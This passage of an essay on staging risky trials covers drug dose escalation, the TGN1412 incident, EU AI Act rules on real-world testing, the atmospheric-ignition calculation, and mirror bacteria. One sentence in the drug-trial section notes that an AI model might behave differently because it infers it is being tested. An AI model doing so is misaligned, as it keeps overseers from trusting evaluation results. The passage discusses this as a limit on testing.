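The rule is easy to follow but not very reliable. A dose that seriously harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing, made up of a 34% chance with the first three patients and a 15% chance after the extra three. Researchers accept this partly because the patients are seriously ill and the next increase is limited. Newer designs use a statistical model to pool the evidence from all the doses.

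Even a tiny starting dose can be too high. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The doctors had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, which was too soon to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others. Researchers now commonly give a risky new drug to one person first and wait. An AI developer that runs hundreds of first trials in parallel also loses the chance to see harm in one trial before starting the rest.

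Large drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. AI developers could copy this fairly easily, but two other features of drug trials are harder to copy. First, a drug stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, whereas Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Second, a drug can't behave differently because it is in a trial, but an AI model might, since models sometimes infer that they may be in a test.

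### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act applies some of the same ideas to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 60 lets companies test these systems in real-world conditions before selling them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* gives the reasons and main conditions. A company must send a testing plan to the national authority, register the test (with limited exceptions), protect vulnerable groups and have competent staff oversee the test. People must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.

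Participants must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to tell them the purpose and expected length of the test, that they can leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Police tests do not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more months.

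Article 60 became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had widened it to cover AI in products such as medical devices, in addition to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. The main safety requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. Companies can therefore already run tests to prepare for those requirements.

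The omnibus also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. States that do so must adopt a framework, alone or jointly with other states, that requires the company to agree a testing plan with the authorities. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but it doesn't have to include the one on reversing decisions, understandably, because nobody can reverse a collision. The rules therefore require reversibility where it is easiest to provide, such as in hiring, where an employer can reread a rejected application. A country that lets companies test delivery robots has to rely on speed limits and supervision instead.

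Consent has a similar gap, because it protects the people who take part in a test but not a pedestrian who walks past the robot.

### When theory had to replace the test

Sometimes the first full trial could cause the very disaster it is meant to test for. Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb in the 1940s considered whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Exploding a bomb would show whether this could happen, but nobody would survive to use the result if it did.

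They settled the question by calculation. Before the first test in July 1945, several of them found persuasive reasons why the fire couldn't spread, and in 1946 three physicists at Los Alamos, including Edward Teller, wrote up a full argument. For each temperature, they compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would add to the air with the energy that electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that they react about as readily as their size allows. They also assumed that the energy stays where the reaction produces it. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

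Exaggerating the danger made the argument stronger, because most errors in the assumptions would mean the real risk was lower. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the physicists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. They wanted more measurements of how nitrogen reacts, which a laboratory can make on a harmless scale. A more reassuring calculation in 1979 found that even the oceans would burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

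How much should anyone trust such an argument? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, or about 8,000 expected deaths with eight billion people at risk.

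Making the calculated risk smaller hardly reduces the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at less than 10^-40. With the same chances of a flaw, the total risk would still be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues' figure of a one in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed may be too low. They estimate that hospital staff get 1 to 2% of doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and lives are at stake. A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

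### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had begun early work towards mirror organisms when Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against making one in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024). Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria.

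Immune systems mostly recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror-image bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Staging the trial wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers could make the mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to lose this dependence, or someone else could engineer the dependence out. High-security laboratories also have accidents. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a study of about 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. A rare escape is manageable for most germs, but mirror bacteria might be impossible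 to remove once they had spread.

The main scientific dispute is whether mirror bacteria would spread at all. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* uses population models to argue that this is highly unlikely, because they would find little usable food and ordinary microbes would outcompete them. A reply on the annotation site Hypothesis objects that the study repeatedly neglects how much mirror bacteria would gain by escaping predators.

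Both points matter, because a population grows whenever births exceed deaths. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate. If mirror bacteria divide a quarter as often but die a fifth as often, they grow by about 5% a day and double in two weeks. If they divide a sixth as often and still die a fifth as often, they die out. Nobody knows the real figures for every pond, soil and host.

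Safer experiments can narrow them down, partly because the problem is symmetrical. If mirror bacteria would struggle on ordinary food, ordinary bacteria should struggle on mirror food in much the same way. Cooper and Sweere therefore suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. Researchers can also expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. These tests don't put ecosystems at risk, although they can't recreate all the conditions in one.

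We also lose fairly little by refusing to create mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror molecules to continue, since these could make long-lasting drugs and chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. And if nobody builds the bacteria, knowing precisely how they would spread would change few decisions. Because the trial has little value and its worst outcome is about as bad as possible, the case for refusing it is very strong even if the sceptics are probably right.

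One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, because anyone can claim that an experiment might end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a larger possible disaster should lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, and it discusses this objection, usually called Pascal's mugging. The mirror-life warning is not arbitrary, because it describes a specific mechanism and experiments on mirror molecules support parts of it. The atmosphere warning also described a specific mechanism, but calculations counted against it.

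### Who may decide for everyone else

A volunteer in a drug trial can accept a risk for themselves, and a town can hold a hearing about a chemical plant, but nobody can get consent from everyone on Earth or from people who aren't born yet.

The best argument for letting the scientists decide is that they understand the risk. If every outsider had a veto, one frightened person or one business rival could block a trial that would save thousands of lives. Patients waiting for a new drug are outsiders too, and they suffer when a trial is blocked.

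But scientists also stand to gain from their experiments, and they may share the same blind spots. Before the underwater nuclear tests of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Although the water didn't ignite, he was right about the outsider's view. Experts can establish how large a risk is, but that doesn't give them the right to impose it on others.

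Experts, including some who oppose the trial, should estimate its risk. A separate body that answers to the people at risk, and gains nothing from the experiment, should decide whether to accept that risk. No single government answers to everyone exposed to a worldwide risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

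Voluntary restraint is weak protection because the most optimistic laboratory can expose everyone to a trial that the others refused to run. Suppose ten laboratories could each run a disastrous trial, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If the trial needed the agreement of at least six of the ten, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. In practice it would fall less, because the laboratories read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes.
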